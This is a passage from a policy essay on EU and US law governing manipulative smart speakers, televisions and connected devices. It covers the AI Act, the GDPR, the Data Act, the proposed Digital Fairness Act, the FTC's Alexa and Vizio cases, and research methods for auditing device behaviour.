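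The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the ban in place. The Act's transparency duties are also in effect, so companies must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, but do not have to explain why the system started the conversation.

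### Rules for connected products

Data protection law could stop the speaker earlier, by restricting what the company does with her readings. In *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) argued that companies generally need a person's unambiguous consent to use personal data for targeted advertising. He rejected some social networks' suggestion that the processing was part of their contract with the user, because silence does not normally make a contract. If it did, a car dealer could demand payment from any customer who failed to object to an offer.

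The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about Meta's personalised advertising in 2023. The article also anticipated that such advertising would spread to objects. It mentions shop mannequins with built-in cameras and a Japanese drinks machine that estimated customers' age and gender to recommend a drink. It quotes a 2013 letter in which Google told the American securities regulator that it and other companies could soon place advertisements on fridges, car dashboards and thermostats.

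The speaker's maker would therefore need the woman's consent to time its prompts by her pulse, and explicit consent if the readings count as health data. She could also object to direct marketing at any time. These rules protect her less from her own family, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. A husband who reads her sleep log in the family's app is probably exempt, although the company that stores it is not. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a home camera that also filmed the street fell outside the exemption, so a neighbour with a doorbell camera may have legal duties.

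The GDPR itself may change. PL&B's *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer commissioner, told a conference he expected negotiations on amending the GDPR to reach their final stage in the autumn.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users access to the data that their connected products generate and lets them have it sent to someone else, such as a repair firm. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make this data accessible. But the right covers readings and excludes most of what a company infers from them. The woman could get her pulse and the times at which the speaker played a prompt, but not the score that rated her as tired. The rights belong to the user, meaning the person who owns or rents the product, so a guest has none.

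The Cyber Resilience Act aims to protect products from attackers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Some products face stricter checks, including home voice assistants, baby monitors and connected toys. These rules don't cover how a manufacturer uses its own product to influence people, so it could still use a secure speaker to sell them things when they are tired.

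### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The new regulation would apply directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason for the change is that the Commission can only enforce directly applicable rules. It could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

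The proposal covers voice assistants and devices in two ways. Its general rules apply to any business dealing with consumers, online or offline, so they include a sales pitch from a smart speaker. Article 10 also prohibits "online interfaces" that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act defines "online interface" as any software, so if the final law adopts the same meaning, a speaker's software should qualify even without a screen. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it could apply to an interface that manipulates someone into a needless €15 purchase.

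Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for people. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), this includes any software that can reorder household supplies unprompted. On first use, the customer must choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. If the provider earns anything for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, it must disclose this and get confirmation every time, whatever the customer chose.

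This would address part of Brey's worry about George's bathroom mirror. If the travel company paid the mirror's maker, the mirror would have to disclose the payment before George could accept the trip. It could still time the offer for when he looked most exhausted. Article 26 covers only contracts, so it would not apply to the television assistant that recommends the more profitable of two films when the viewer's subscription already includes both. The general rules might apply, since the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision.

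The proposal is less clear about how it would treat fatigue. Existing law lets regulators judge a practice by its effect on consumers who are vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The new wording adds misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, and list AI agents among the subjects that need further study.

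Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Tiredness at the end of an ordinary working day probably isn't serious enough to meet the new test, although a prompt may work best then. The Commission's impact assessment had also favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans it only for minors and for sensitive data such as health information.

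Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that people would still have to protect themselves. The proposal mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet 58% of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. An off switch is even less useful in a shared room, where the person who uses the speaker most may not have the password.

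A separate proposal from September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, would require safeguards against AI designs that are likely to make children emotionally dependent. It covers AI companions and general chatbots, so it could affect talking toys. Morrison Foerster do not expect it to be adopted before 2028.

### Alexa's recordings and television viewing

American regulators have mostly relied on general laws against deception and on a law protecting children's data. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking both. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that it deleted recordings when parents asked but kept some of the transcripts. The recordings were useful for improving Alexa because children's speech differs from adults'.

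Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, about $31 per child's profile, under an order that a federal court approved in July 2023. The order bars Amazon from using children's voice recordings to improve its products after a parent has asked the company to delete them. It also required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles.

The retained transcripts were in the company's databases, so parents could not have discovered them through the app, and researchers could not have found them by watching the speaker's network traffic. Finding them took an investigator with the power to demand documents. However, the case was about keeping data, and the FTC did not claim that Alexa had influenced what any child did.

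Televisions have produced similar cases. Many sets use automatic content recognition, which samples the picture or sound, turns each sample into a compact fingerprint and compares it with a library of known programmes. This lets it identify what is playing even from a games console or a DVD. The FTC and the state of New Jersey alleged that Vizio had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions without properly telling their owners, and had sold the data together with details such as age and income. In 2017 Vizio settled for $2.2 million, about 20 cents per television, and agreed to delete most of the older data and get clear consent in future.

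In December 2025 Texas sued five television manufacturers, Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, over the same technology. The state alleged that their sets could capture the screen every 500 milliseconds and that owners had not knowingly agreed to this. A Texas court temporarily ordered Hisense to stop collecting data from people in the state. In early 2026 Texas announced that Samsung had agreed to collect viewing data only with a customer's express consent and to rewrite its disclosures. The agreement did not settle the suits against the other four companies. Regulators were still arguing about consent screens eight years after the Vizio settlement, which is some evidence that one modest settlement does not change the practices of an industry.

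### Recording the traffic

Researchers without legal powers can still learn a good deal from outside a device. The simplest method is to connect it to a router that records everything passing through:

1. The researchers reset the device and connect it through their own router.
2. They do one thing at a time, such as asking for the weather or switching on a lamp, and leave the device idle in between.
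3. The router logs when the device sends data, how much it sends and to which addresses.
4. They repeat the sequence with one change, such as a privacy setting, and compare the logs.

The contents of a device's network traffic are usually encrypted, so researchers infer what the device is doing from the traffic's destinations, sizes and timing. Jingjing Ren and colleagues used this approach on 81 devices in American and British laboratories for *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (2019). They found that 72 of the devices contacted at least one company other than the manufacturer. Some of those companies only provided storage, so contact alone is not evidence of tracking.

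Gianluca Anselmi and colleagues applied the method to content recognition in *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024). They tested Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States, with tracking on and off, using an aerial, streaming apps, and a laptop or console connected by cable. The LG set captured a sample every 10 milliseconds and sent a batch of fingerprints every 15 seconds. The Samsung set captured one every 500 milliseconds and sent a batch every minute. Both sets kept sending fingerprints when they served only as a screen for another device, so someone who plugs in a laptop to avoid the television's own software may still be tracked.

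When the researchers opted out, the traffic to the recognition servers stopped. They also found no sign of recognition while people watched third-party apps such as Netflix. But on the manufacturers' own free channels, the sets used recognition in the United States and not in Britain, so a test run only in London would have missed it.

### Giving a speaker false interests

Network traffic can show that data left the house but not what the company did with it. To study that, researchers create test accounts that differ only in their apparent interests and compare what each account receives afterwards.

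In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Umar Iqbal and colleagues tested whether advertisers learn about people's interests from their use of Amazon's speakers. They gave each of nine accounts an interest, such as fashion, pets or wine, by installing 50 popular Alexa apps in that category and talking to them. A control account used no apps. They then visited websites with a browser logged in to each account. Many sites auction their advertising space inside the visitor's browser, so the researchers could read the bids. If advertisers consistently offer more for the wine account than for the control account, information about its interests has probably reached them.

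Advertisers bid more for the accounts with interests, up to 30 times as much as for the control, though the typical difference was far smaller. The researchers also found differences in the audio advertisements the speakers played. When they requested the accounts' data from Amazon, some files contained interests the company had inferred. Amazon called many of the conclusions inaccurate or speculative and said it did not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. Both sides could be right, since Amazon can use an interest to place advertisements without passing on the words that revealed it.

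The experiment is good evidence that talking to a smart speaker affects the ads a person gets elsewhere. It did not test whether anyone bought more as a result, because test accounts don't buy anything.

### What a test household can miss

An inspector who used these methods on the speaker that sells to tired people could easily find nothing wrong. Suppose it uses the tactic only in the 2% of households where it works best. If an inspector sets up 20 realistic test households, and each has an independent 2% chance of selection, the chance that all of them escape is

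0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Two out of three inspections would find nothing wrong with the speaker. The inspector would need to test 149 households for a 95% chance of including at least one affected home. The odds could be worse in practice, because a test account has no pulse or bad nights to detect and so may never be identified as a promising customer.

A short test can also miss a slow change. If the speaker needs three months of replies to learn when its owner gives in, a two-week inspection will record only how it behaves before it has learned this. The thermostat that drifted from 21°C to 18°C would pass an afternoon's inspection. Updates can also make an accurate report out of date. In March 2025, for example, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners in the United States stop their voice recordings from being sent to its servers.

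Processing on the device creates a different blind spot. It keeps the woman's readings at home, but it also hides the rule for timing advertisements from anyone outside the company. A speaker could download ten advertisements at three in the morning, estimate her tiredness on its own chip and use the estimate to time one of them. The router would record a small nightly download and no traffic when the advertisement played that evening.

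Inspectors could learn more by studying real homes. The Data Act lets users send their readings to a third party, which could be a university. If 1,000 volunteers shared their pulse and the times of the speaker's prompts, researchers could test whether, at a given hour of the day, prompts came more often when people were tired. The volunteers would not be typical, and researchers still could not tell whether the software was responding to fatigue or to something that goes with it, such as a quiet house.

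The company's own experiments would be better evidence. A firm that tunes its prompts has probably compared versions on thousands of customers, so it may already have the answer. European product regulators can demand technical documents and access to embedded software when needed to check compliance. Independent researchers have no such power over a smart speaker. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this doesn't cover ordinary household devices.

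### A right to mental self-determination

Faraoni thinks Europe needs more than better enforcement. People have rights to keep information private and to hold and express a thought, but Faraoni argues that none of these clearly protects the process of forming a thought. A hypernudge can interfere with that process even if nobody reads a person's diary or censors their opinions. Faraoni therefore proposes that the law expressly recognise a right to mental self-determination, which existing rights already presuppose. It would protect people from manipulation in Jacobs's sense.

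The argument relies partly on the idea that something counts as a choice only if the person can give reasons for it. This seems too demanding. Many people could not say why they chose one tea over another, yet nobody has violated their rights. The argument gets more support from the two conditions for manipulation, that an influence is hidden and that it exploits a weakness. Both fit the speaker well, and unlike the AI Act's ban, they do not depend on how much money the woman lost.

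Others think consumer law already has the necessary tools. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that distort consumers' decisions, whatever technology the trader uses. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that TikTok and other platforms saw very little need for new rules when consulted on the act. They have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but the Commission's 2024 review also found the existing directives still relevant, though only partly successful. DSA Observatory (2026) takes a middle position. It proposes extending the definitions in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive so that exploiting somebody's digital vulnerability would clearly breach a trader's duty of care, without creating a new fundamental right.

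Domínguez de Olazábal points out that deceptive design has spread even though existing law often prohibits it. That is a reason to doubt that the current rules are enough, but it is also an argument against creating a new right. If regulators struggle to prove unfairness under detailed consumer rules, they won't find it easier to prove interference with the formation of a thought. A list of banned practices, which the proposed Act includes, is less ambitious than a new right but much easier to enforce.

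A fundamental right would cover more relationships than consumer law, which applies to businesses dealing with consumers. Consumer law does not protect an office worker whose employer adjusts the lighting to keep people at their desks longer, or someone waiting in a government building that steers visitors away from the complaints desk. Chile offers some evidence that courts can use such rights. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from a customer's headset. That case concerned stored recordings, which a court can identify and order a company to erase. To protect the office worker, a judge would first have to decide how much the lighting had caused the worker to stay late.
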